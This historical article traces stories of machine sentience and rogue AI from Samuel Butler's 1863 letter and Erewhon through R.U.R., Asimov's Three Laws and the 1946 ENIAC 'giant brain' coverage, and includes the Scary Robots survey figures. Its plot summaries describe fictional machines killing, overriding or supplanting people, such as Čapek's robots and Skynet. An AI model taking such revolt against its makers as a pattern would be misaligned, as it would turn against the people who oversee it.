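# Origins of public narratives about machine sentience and rogue AI before 2022

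## Machine sentience, rogue AI and the stories told about them

Public narratives about machine sentience and rogue AI are the recurring stories in which a machine comes to feel, or turns against the people who built it. They appear in novels, plays and films, and also in news, warnings and forecasts from journalists, scientists and companies. The idea of an artificial servant dates back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices. The modern stories began in the 1860s, and by 2021 they had spread through theatre, newspapers, computer science, Hollywood and online discussion groups. Since 2023 some critics have claimed that interested parties manufactured the fear of AI. Judging that claim requires knowing where the stories came from, who repeated them and what the tellers stood to gain.

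### The terms

The 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* uses the widest academic definition of a narrative, which is any collection of texts, images and events that tells a story. The report, by the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, counts press coverage and science communication as narratives alongside novels and films, because together they shape how people receive the technology. A narrower definition is more useful for tracing origins. Under it, a narrative is a recurring story pattern, in fiction or factual writing, about what a technology is and where it leads, so a plot shared by many films is a narrative but a single film is not.

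Philosophers mostly use "consciousness" to mean having any subjective experience at all. "Sentience" often has a narrower meaning, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A machine that experienced colours but felt nothing good or bad would be conscious without being sentient. Storytellers and newspapers rarely distinguish the two, so "machine sentience" can cover both a machine's supposed capacity for feelings and its supposed capacity for experiences.

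A rogue AI is an artificial system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In much fiction it does so out of malice, but a system can also go rogue by pursuing a badly specified goal to the letter. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that people go wrong about superintelligence mainly by imagining it as humanlike. This warning is hard to follow in fiction because stories need characters.

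Sentience and revolt are separate themes, though popular accounts treat them as one. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so thoroughly that they forbid driving, sport and sharp tools, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The robots are frightening whether or not they feel anything. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company sells digital creatures that learn to talk and form attachments, then goes out of business, and a few owners struggle to keep theirs running and protect them from abuse. The creatures threaten nobody, and the reader worries instead about what people will do to them.

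Many of the best-known stories join machine sentience with rebellion. In *The Terminator* (1984), as Baker describes it, the military system Skynet gains self-awareness and then perceives humans as a threat. Other films tie danger to the absence of feeling. The British Film Institute's list *10 great films about artificial intelligence* presents Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) as a film in which artificial humans are evil because they lack a heart, and *Blade Runner* (1982) as a response to Lang, with androids capable of empathy. Since sentience can make a machine more frightening in one story and less so in another, evidence about the origin of one theme is not necessarily evidence about the origin of the other.

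### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme Centre produced the most widely used classification of these stories. For their 2019 paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted some of the basic hopes and fears in them into four pairs, each matching a hope with a corresponding fear.

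The first hope is immortality, that AI-driven medicine might let people live far longer. The matching fear is inhumanity, because a person who replaces enough of their body to go on living may stop being the same person, or a person at all. Ease is the hope for a life free of drudgery, and the matching fear is obsolescence, because a machine that takes over the drudgery may take the job too. Gratification is the hope that machines will fulfil people's desires, including the desire for company, and the matching fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. Dominance is the hope of gaining power over others through AI weapons and defences, and the matching fear is an uprising, in which these systems turn on their owners.

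Each hope in the scheme depends on people keeping control of the machine, or of what it does to their lives, and each fear is about losing that control. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explains why hopes turn so easily into fears. To fulfil the hopes, people must imagine machines with humanlike qualities, and those same qualities would leave the machines free to refuse. For example, a robot soldier is worth having only if it can judge a situation and act without waiting for orders, but such a soldier can also judge that its commander is the problem.

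The Royal Society also describes an analysis of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. Members of the public raised the same concern when the Society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an account of the research programme behind the Society's report, likewise treats control as central to many of the themes. The same Cambridge group contributed to most of this work, so the findings are not independent evidence. In a separate study, Paula Murphy examined more than 50 films and summarised her findings in The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*. She found that film-makers linked the fear of AI to the cold war in the 1950s, the space race in the 1960s and 1970s, video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s,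 while the fear itself stayed "remarkably consistent".

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public for *Scary Robots* (2019) to find out who had heard these stories and who believed them. They turned the four pairs into eight short statements and showed them to an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. People who had never heard of AI, or were unsure, answered no further questions about it. The others said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated on ten-point scales how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true. The table gives the share who had heard of each idea and the shares whose ratings fell in the three points at the relevant end of the scale.

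| Story | Statement, in brief | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine could let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We over-rely on machines, which replace humans | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
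| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Uprising was the third best-known of the eight stories, behind the two about work and convenience, and nearly twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely (30% against 16%). Two of the supposed hopes, gratification and dominance, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that their wording blurred obsolescence and alienation, which affects the figures for both, because the statement about obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

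The survey has a more serious limit as evidence of origins, because "in the media or in conversation" covers films, newspapers and talk in the pub, and the answers cannot show which of them carried the story. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI in their own words, which the researchers consider too few to support a conclusion. None of the eight statements concerns what a machine might feel, and even the one for uprising is only about power. The figures are therefore evidence about the fear of losing control and offer almost no evidence about belief in conscious machines.

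Cave and Dihal's four pairs also describe only what Cave and colleagues call "Anglophone Western narratives". The Royal Society acknowledges the same limit in its own report and uses Japan to illustrate what may lie outside it. In Britain, the image most often used to represent an intelligent machine is the Terminator. In Japan it is Doraemon, a blue robot cat, and Japanese fiction more often presents such machines as friends or tools than as servants. These two examples are not a comparative study. Cave and Dihal have since edited a volume, *Imagining AI*, with chapters on French, Italian and German material among others. The four pairs are best read as describing what English-speaking audiences have heard, and they can't settle whether people everywhere naturally fear a machine uprising.

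### Who tells these stories, and what they gain

Writers and film-makers want an audience, and audiences like conflict. The Royal Society points out that a perfect world makes a dull story, so a disaster is easier to sell than a utopia. Studios also tend to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which helps to explain why the Terminator franchise, begun in 1984, was still shaping the public's picture of AI more than thirty years later. These incentives favour stories about AI disasters even when nobody involved plans it or has an opinion about AI.

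Journalists face similar pressure and have less time. Familiar, alarming headlines attract readers and therefore advertising, and stock pictures save time. The Royal Society found that much of the British press favoured images of the Terminator for articles on AI safety.

Scientists can gain funding and standing from bold claims about AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) notes that the term "artificial intelligence" was introduced in a 1955 proposal that also asked for research money. Grand promises are risky, though, because a field that fails to deliver loses public confidence. Companies gain customers and investors when people believe their products are powerful, and Rehak suspects business motives behind some of the continuing talk of machines with general, humanlike intelligence. Campaigners gain attention for their cause, which may bring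 donations, recruits and new laws. Reassuring stories also benefit firms that want no regulation, because people who believe them see nothing to regulate.

A motive is easy to find, because almost everyone who has told one of these stories had some reason to want it heard, including people who sincerely believed it. In 2018 the Royal Society listed the question of who benefits from AI narratives, and why, as a subject that still needed research, and suggested studying funding, personal charisma and networks of influence. Its broader claim that narratives affect research and regulation rests on discussions at four workshops with more than 150 experts, and the Society acknowledges that its report is not a systematic review. The claim is plausible, but someone still has to demonstrate the effect of any particular story.

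Four terms distinguish how narratives spread. Inheritance is when a later teller takes a story from an earlier one, which a historian can show through citation, acknowledgement or copied wording. Amplification is spending, publicity or repetition that brings an existing narrative to more people. Opportunistic adoption is taking up an existing narrative because it serves one's interests. Manufacture is the deliberate, coordinated and concealed production of a narrative that would not otherwise have circulated as widely.

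The same person can do several of these at once. A picture editor who puts a Terminator on a report about AI safety inherits an image and amplifies a fear, quite possibly without giving it much thought. A donor who pays for research into a danger he believes in amplifies fear of it without being cynical. Manufacture is a much stronger accusation than the other three, because the accuser has to show coordination, concealment, and that the story would have been much less common otherwise.

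### Why 2022 is the dividing line

Two events in 2022 greatly expanded public discussion. In June the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's experimental conversation program LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim, placed him on leave and dismissed him the following month. People had credited chat programs with minds since ELIZA in the 1960s, but Lemoine worked at one of the world's largest technology companies, and the argument spread worldwide within days.

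Then, in November, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a web browser could try. Rehak writes that AI became an urgent issue for society "virtually overnight", because journalists, politicians and private individuals could all test the technology. Until then, people outside the field had known AI mostly through stories, along with voice assistants or translation programs. Now the public had first-hand experience, and several of the people telling stories about AI were also selling products or fighting over laws. So many people were talking about AI that it became far harder to trace who had taken an idea from whom.

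The date also matters to the accusation that the narrative was manufactured, because a campaign that began after ChatGPT's release cannot have created a narrative that was already widespread in 2021. Such a campaign could still have made it much more prominent.

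## Evolving machines and rebellious robots, 1863 to 1942

The first of these stories with a well-documented influence on later ones came from Samuel Butler (1835–1902), who sailed for New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep and read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory to clocks and steam engines and concluded that machines would one day rule the earth.

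Butler combined two ideas that were already in print and asked what would then become of people. The future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli had marvelled at "machines making machines" in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), as *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) points out. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by asking his readers to imagine boats that could breed. Taylor and Dorin quote the passage in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their 2020 book on self-reproducing machines.

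### Butler's argument

He began by arguing that machinery had developed rapidly, from the lever to the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, while plants and animals had hardly changed. He then proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, with species, extinctions and useless leftover organs. Watches might replace clocks, for instance, and clocks would then become extinct like the dinosaurs. In this kingdom, human convenience took the place of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best.

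Engineers were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and Butler thought this would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The machines would surpass people in strength and self-control, having no envy, greed or guilty conscience. People would be fed and treated well, as their horses and dogs were, and might be better off for it.

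Butler recognized that reproduction was the weak point in his argument. He first said that humans would always produce the young machines, which gave the machines a reason to treat people kindly. A few lines later he conceded that machines might develop reproductive organs, because people had an interest in making them do so and machines already helped to make other machines. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun.

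In the letter, people gradually hand control to machines because each improvement is worth having, and they never face a moment at which to refuse. No machine rebels or wishes anyone harm.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is an older ancestor of these stories. Victor Frankenstein makes a single creature out of flesh and abandons it. The creature is lonely and takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. Its grievances drive the plot, whereas Butler's machines have none. Both stories raise the fear that the creations will breed. Taylor and Dorin note that Victor stops work on a female companion because he fears that "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth". Victor can end the danger by destroying one unfinished body, but nobody in Butler's world can do the same because machines are made throughout the economy.

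### Limbs, molluscs and mechanical consciousness

Butler returned to England in 1864. On 1 July 1865 a London paper, *The Reasoner*, published "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his 1863 letter. Four weeks later *The Press* printed his *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), in which he dismissed the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself.

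Butler now wrote that it was a mistake to regard machines as creatures, and that they were extra limbs. He argued that humans have been adding parts to their bodies ever since some ancestral ape picked up a stick. His examples included an umbrella for wet weather, a pocket-book for memory, and a railway train that serves as a foot for five hundred people at once. In his view, machines can't supplant humanity because they are part of it. He also concluded that because a rich man can attach more limbs than a poor one, the rich and the poor differ more in physical organisation than any two races do.

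Both views went into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. A scholar's treatise persuaded them to, and Butler gives it at length in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". The main addition is the idea that machines could become conscious. The treatise opens by arguing that anyone who saw the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, and knew no science would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. Machines likewise have little consciousness now, but the scholar argues that this is no security against "the ultimate development of mechanical consciousness", because molluscs don't have much either and machines are changing far faster than molluscs did.

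This argument shows only that present appearances can't rule out conscious machines, and doesn't explain how one would come about. But it is an early and unusually explicit statement of the theme, made about seventy years before the first electronic computers.

The scholar also gives a better answer to the objection that machines cannot reproduce. Few machines copy themselves, but most are made by other machines, and a plant that needs a bee to pollinate it still reproduces. Machines as a group can therefore reproduce even if no single machine can. People keep improving machines because they profit from each improvement, and so the machines live off them like parasites. Butler gives the theory of limbs to a second Erewhonian writer, who is friendlier to machinery. Even that writer fears that easier lives will let the human body waste away until it is "purely rudimentary".

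### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took these chapters for an attack on Darwin, which Butler quickly denied. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the takeover of the machines an "obviously absurd theory", which he had developed for fun and "without a particle of serious meaning". He said his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature, and that he wanted to show how easily a clever writer could make nonsense plausible. He had kept this to himself partly because the novel was already irreligious enough and because explaining the joke would have spoiled it.

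In his preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler repeated the denial and hinted at the other target without naming it. After visiting Darwin's house, he wrote him another letter, saying he had now put himself straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

This is good evidence that he didn't mean to mock Darwin. It is weaker evidence of what he believed about machines, since he admired Darwin and had good reason to placate him, and it covers only the takeover. He seems to have meant the theory of limbs seriously. In a letter reproduced in his *Note-Books*, he said he had weighed nearly every sentence of the *Lucubratio Ebria* manuscript and written it "upon tea, not upon whiskey". Almost forty years later, in his preface of 1901, he traced his theory of heredity back to that article and still thought the theory "quite sound".

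Taylor and Dorin go further and treat the quotations from "The Book of the Machines" as Butler's own opinions, because the chapters grew out of his earlier essays. That is hard to reconcile with his telling Darwin that the idea had been a joke from the start. Most likely he believed that machines were extra limbs for humans and was only playing with the idea that they would take over. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired him, called him "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual with the impossible until readers couldn't tell them apart.

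### Who took the idea from whom

*Erewhon* sold out its first edition in about three weeks. Butler credited two early reviews, but it also helped that the book came out anonymously and many readers took it for a sequel to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's popular novel *The Coming Race* (1871). When Butler's name became public two months later, sales fell by 90 percent. Still, the book stayed in print, and some later writers acknowledged using it.

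Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is the clearest literary case of Butler's direct influence, which Forster acknowledged in a 1951 essay. In the story, people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their food, medicine and music, and their bodies have grown feeble. The Machine repairs itself with a "mending apparatus", and when that breaks down, everything else does too. Forster inherited Butler's fear of dependence on machines, but his Machine never turns on anyone.

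The mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener drew on Butler when they wrote after the Second World War about where thinking machines might lead. In August 1999 Joseph Fineman posted the last of Butler's machine chapters, published in 1872, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology.

In a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), George Eliot imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the unskilled out of work first and the learned afterwards, and eventually the human race dies out. The machines are entirely unconscious, which makes the ending so bleak. They go on producing something like speeches and debates, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

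Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin suggest that his friend Eliza Savage may have prompted the suspicion, and they find the case unproven. Eliot could have reached the idea on her own, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. But her book is full of borrowed phrases and allusions, and the chapter's title, "Shadows of the Coming Race", refers to Bulwer-Lytton, so an unacknowledged allusion to *Erewhon* would fit. When another character asks the narrator where such notions come from, he replies that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

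A paper from about 1867 supports him. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read "Ye Machine" to a small discussion club in Cambridge. He described a device whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. He added that such machines might make others like themselves, with small variations, and that natural selection would then act on those variations. Taylor and Dorin trace his sources to psychology, the philosopher Herbert Spencer and Charles Babbage's calculating engines, and do not list Butler among them. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it can't have influenced the later stories. It does suggest that two people thinking about evolution and machinery in the 1860s could reach similar ideas independently, and that resemblance alone is weak evidence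 of influence.

Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and say that they may have missed work in other languages. Taylor's later *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* adds several writers whom the book left out, including the Hungarian Frigyes Karinthy. Taylor and Dorin also looked only for machines that reproduce or evolve, which excludes Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), in which a chess-playing automaton appears to kill its inventor. Bierce's story is closer to the modern picture of a rogue machine than anything in Butler.

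### R.U.R. and the word "robot"

The machine uprising reached a mass audience through *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. An amateur company in Hradec Králové first performed it on 2 January 1921, about three weeks before it opened at the National Theatre in Prague. The title stands for "Rossum's Universal Robots", the name of a factory. Čapek credited his brother Josef with the word "robot", which comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. A related word, *robotnik*, means both worker and serf, according to *From Automata to Automation*, a scholarly chapter on the play.

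Čapek's robots are made of a substance that behaves like living matter, not of metal. Old Rossum, a scientist who wants to do without God, discovers the substance, and his nephew, who wants to get rich, uses it to make simplified workers. The factory makes livers and brains in vats, spins nerves on bobbins, and assembles the parts as a car plant would. The finished robots look human but lack anything a worker doesn't need, including feelings and the ability to have children.

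Helena Glory arrives on the factory's island to liberate the robots on behalf of a League of Humanity. The managers tell her that robots don't like or want anything, so there is nobody to liberate. Ten years later, robots do most of the world's work and human births have dwindled. Workers who lost their jobs have smashed robots, the authorities have armed robots against the workers, and governments have sent robots to war. Then the robots issue a manifesto to the robots of the world and begin killing people. The managers, besieged in the factory, plan to bargain with the secret formula for making more robots, but then learn that Helena has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

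Taylor and Dorin give the usual explanation for the robots' revolt, which is that a scientist at the factory made some robots more human, with pain and irritability, and these came to despise their masters. In the play he does this partly to please Helena, who hopes that robots with souls will get on better with people. But Busman, the commercial manager, offers a second explanation. He observes that the scientist altered only a few hundred robots out of a vast number, and he blames demand. Everybody wanted cheap labour, so the factory kept making robots until people were hopelessly outnumbered. This explanation places the danger in the market rather than in machines that feel, and it is close to the argument of Butler's scholar. There is no evidence that Čapek had read Butler, however, and Taylor and Dorin claim only a likeness between the two.

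Čapek wrote just after a war fought with industrial weapons, at a time of strikes and revolutions, when Henry Ford's assembly line was the latest development in manufacturing. His first audiences could easily see that the robots were also workers.

Karel Čapek was unhappy with how critics understood *R.U.R.* In London's *Saturday Review* in July 1923, he explained that he had written a comedy partly of science, in which a product of the human brain escapes from human hands, and partly of truth, in which everyone is right. That included the manager who wants to abolish drudgery, the builder Alquist, who thinks hard work is good for people, and the robots. Čapek said he had been more interested in the people than in the robots. He also meant the ending to be hopeful. Two robots, Primus and Helena, fall in love, each offers to die for the other, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

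Audiences in London and New York saw less of that ending. Nigel Playfair's stage version, based on Paul Selver's translation, cut about sixty lines, including most of Alquist's last speech. Čapek sent the missing lines to a friend in England and described them as "suppressed" there. The cuts may help explain why so many critics found the play despairing or called it an updated *Frankenstein*.

By 1923 *R.U.R.* was available in thirty languages. The New York production opened in October 1922 and ran for 184 performances, London followed in April 1923, and in 1938 the BBC broadcast part of the play, the first science fiction shown on television. Its best-documented effect is on vocabulary. "Robot" displaced "automaton" and "android" in one language after another, and its meaning changed as it spread. By 1935 Čapek was protesting in a Prague newspaper that he had never imagined machines of tin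 and cogwheels and that he refused responsibility for them.

### The pulp magazines and Asimov's laws

In America, these stories appeared in the pulps, cheap fiction magazines that multiplied in the 1920s. One of them, *Weird Tales*, published S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" in 1929. Wright extrapolated from the pace of invention in his own day to a future in which machines could service themselves, reproduce and design their own offspring, and so no longer needed people. He presented this as the next stage of evolution.

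In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design successively better machines, but they are on humanity's side. Invaders from another solar system wipe people out, and the machines, having improved themselves enough to win the war, inherit Earth. In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a benevolent device looks after a people so well that they decay, then leaves the planet for their own good.

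Neither writer relied on an uprising. In the 1930s stories that Taylor and Dorin describe, machines tend to outlast people or make them soft, and hatred plays little part. But Taylor and Dorin chose stories about machine reproduction and evolution, so their list can't be used to judge how common robot revolts were in the pulps as a whole.

Isaac Asimov, who grew up reading these magazines, complained that in story after story someone built a robot and the robot destroyed its maker. He later named the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex". He found this silly because people put handles on knives and insulation on wires, so they would surely build safeguards into robots. He also thought *R.U.R.* was a "terribly bad" play, though immortal for introducing the word "robot".

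Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law. Asimov worked the laws out with his editor, John W. Campbell.

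The SF Encyclopedia finds "little evidence" of a Frankenstein complex in the robot stories published around 1940, when Asimov's first one appeared. Two other stories from that time, by F. Orlin Tremaine and Ray Cummings, end with robots nobly sacrificing themselves, and Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (1940) ranks the robot above the humans. Asimov may have been remembering the magazines of his boyhood, or *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein*. Either way, his account is poor evidence that robot revolt dominated the fiction of 1940. Still, his account has become a standard version of the history, probably because he told it often and well.

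Asimov's laws ruled out malicious robots, but robots could still go wrong while obeying them. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order casually, which weakens the pull of the Second Law, obedience, while Speedy's designers have strengthened the Third, self-preservation, because the robot is expensive. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance, babbling, while the men's protection from the heat runs down. One of them breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, which triggers the First Law's requirement to protect humans. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the story that introduced the phrase "Frankenstein complex", an angry technician tells a robot to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical robots.

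## The ENIAC press demonstration of 1946 and the "giant brain"

In February 1946, four years after the story "Runaround", the US Army announced the ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer), a giant electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering had built for it. Many American newspapers called the machine a brain, although the Army's two press releases never used that word.

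### What ENIAC did

The Army needed firing tables, which told gunners how to aim each gun with each kind of shell. C. Dianne Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, quotes an estimate that a single pairing of gun and shell required calculating two to four thousand trajectories, even when the tables allowed only for altitude and range. People whose job title was "computer" did much of this arithmetic on desk calculators. Work on ENIAC began in 1943 and ended in the autumn of 1945, too late for the war. According to Martin, it was first used to check whether a proposed hydrogen bomb design was feasible.

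The machine weighed 30 tons and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes. A technical press release, the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), explains how it worked. Twenty units called accumulators each stored a number of up to ten digits and could add another number to it. Other units multiplied, divided and took square roots. The closest ENIAC came to making a decision was comparing two numbers and following one of two courses depending on which was larger.

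People had to work out everything else in advance. A scientist wrote down the equations and broke them into a sequence of simple operations. Operators then set switches and connected the units. The release says this last step took "a small amount of time". An anniversary post, *ENIAC 75 February 14 2021* (2021), says that entering and debugging a complex problem took weeks, and that a group of women did all the programming.

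### Who staged the demonstration, and why

The War Department decided to make the project public, its Bureau of Public Relations issued the press releases, and the Moore School hosted the demonstration. Martin gives two motives for the publicity. The first was to answer, with a dramatic public success, several leading scientists who had thought ENIAC a waste of government money that should have gone to proven types of calculator. They included Vannevar Bush at MIT and Howard Aiken at Harvard. The second was to get the public to accept spending more taxes on the EDVAC, a successor the Moore School was already developing.

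Martin cites a history of computing for the critics' views but no planning document for the motives. Still, the main release supports her. In it the War Department (1946) named the colonel who had protected the project from competing ones, promised that future machines would be much cheaper, and listed industries and government agencies that had expressed interest. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 16th* similarly says that the dedication ceremony served to show off the school's leadership and the Army's foresight. The machine's inventors, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, had their own interests. Six weeks after the ceremony they resigned from the school because they refused to give up their patent rights to the EDVAC, and later created the UNIVAC, a computer for business. The Army, the school and the inventors all wanted ENIAC to look impressive, but they didn't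 need people to believe that it could think.

Later accounts disagree about the date. Martin puts the press conference on Saturday 14 February 1946 and the news stories in the next day's Sunday papers. But 14 February was a Thursday, as the releases confirm by giving Saturday 16 February as the publication date. Most of the headlines Martin cites are from Friday 15 February. That day, The Pittsburgh Press' *Supercalculator gives answers in minutes to problems scientists work on for months* (1946) reported that the War Department would dedicate the machine "today", and Technical.ly's *ENIAC* (2011) also gives Friday as the date of the public debut.

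The press may have seen ENIAC before its formal dedication. *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)*, a chronology on a personal website, lists a press conference on 1 February and the dedication on 15 February. That fits the press releases, whose last pages are dated 30 January. Most likely, reporters saw a preview on 1 February under an embargo, and the ceremony followed two weeks later. Papers published the story on the 15th, so either the Army lifted the embargo early or editors ignored it.

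The mathematician Arthur Burks ran the press demonstration and described it in a 1974 talk. He announced that he would add 5,000 numbers together and pushed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up, so they saw nothing. The main part of the show addressed this problem by comparing ENIAC's speed with that of a shell. Burks chose a trajectory that a real shell would take 30 seconds to fly. ENIAC computed it in 20 seconds, whereas a person needed three days and the best mechanical device needed half an hour.

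A group photograph showed the eight men considered responsible for ENIAC. Newspapers preferred pictures of a huge room full of wires and switches, with a few small figures walking about. Martin thinks these people looked as though they were serving the machine, and compares the effect to *Metropolis*.

### From "mathematical robot" to "brain"

In its main release, the Army called ENIAC a "mathematical robot", supplying one of the popular images. It also said that the machine "cannot do creative thinking" and that people would still have to analyse each problem and set up the work. "Brain" came from elsewhere, most likely from newspaper editors. The Associated Press report began with a "30-ton monster", and Washington's *Evening Star* ran it under a headline about an electronic calculator that used the principle of the abacus. A Providence paper's headline also mentioned the 30 tons and the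 abacus, but called the calculator an electronic "brain". Both papers were probably using the same report, in which case the Providence paper chose the word itself.

Editors also simplified the facts. According to the press release, ENIAC's first problem would have taken one trained person 100 years, and the machine finished it in two weeks, of which two hours were electronic computing. People spent most of the two weeks reviewing the results and the details of operation. The *Baltimore Sun* left the two weeks out of its headline, "100-Year Problem Done in 2 Hours", and other papers did much the same.

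Martin's study is the main source for this coverage. She collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and reworked part of her earlier paper *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993). She analysed the headlines, reasoning that many people read no further. She used the nouns to identify what each writer compared ENIAC to: a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer. She used the adjectives to identify its supposed attributes, chiefly fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious, and the verbs to identify the actions writers credited to it. Her examples include "Magic Brain", "Mechanical Einstein" and "It Won't Mind the Baby – Yet". In June 1946 *Mechanix Illustrated* printed a picture of ENIAC on top of a picture of a human brain.

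She doesn't say how many headlines fell into each category, so it is hard to judge how dominant the "brain" label was. Of the 26 headlines she prints from 15 February, nine call the machine a brain. She also files a tenth under "brain", but it describes ENIAC as the "Brain Child" of its inventor, which is an ordinary phrase for an invention. The *New York Times* called ENIAC a computer, and the *Washington Post* and *Boston Daily Globe* called it a calculator. Her printed examples may not match the proportions in the full set, so this count is only a rough check. It suggests that "brain" was a very common label on the first day, but not the standard one.

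The articles came from the papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff, which had become evidence in a lawsuit. Martin assumed they were representative of the national coverage. They may be, but people don't necessarily keep a fair sample of the articles about their own work.

The evidence for "conscious" is especially thin. The only headline she prints with the word, from the *Los Alamos Times*, announced that local men had helped make ENIAC "Atom-Conscious", meaning they had put it to work on atomic problems. The same article called the machine a "mathematical Frankenstein" but praised its speed and freedom from error. The press of 1946 mostly told readers that a machine could be cleverer than they were, and none of the headlines in her lists credits ENIAC with feelings or describes it turning on anyone.

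### The people who objected

ENIAC's builders tried to correct the "giant brain" impression from the first day. The *Baltimore Sun* reported that Mauchly "took pains" to explain that the calculator did not replace original human thinking but freed scientists from drudgery. The wording is almost identical to a sentence in the War Department's release, which the reporter had evidently read. The *New York Journal-American* printed a similar warning under a headline about a "Robot Brain".

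In October 1946 Mauchly replied to a high-school student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". He thought bigger and faster machines would increase the country's need for mathematicians, because somebody had to decide which arithmetic the machines should do.

The best-known objection came from Britain. Douglas Hartree, a physicist and mathematician who had gone to the Moore School to test ENIAC, described it in *Nature* on 12 October as "An Electronic Calculating Machine". On 1 November *The Times* of London published an article headed "An Electronic Brain", whose subheading mentioned valves (vacuum tubes) "with a memory". Hartree complained about the headline in a letter, which the paper printed the next week under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

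His letter had little effect. Martin reports that on 6 November, within days of the article he had objected to, a press release for the British government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced a new "Automatic Brain", the Automatic Computing Engine that Alan Turing was designing. American papers then treated the subject as a race, with headlines about a British robot that would out-think the American one. When a newspaper asked Turing about it, he rejected any suggestion that the machine could fully replace the human brain, and said that the recent fashion for belittling human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism".

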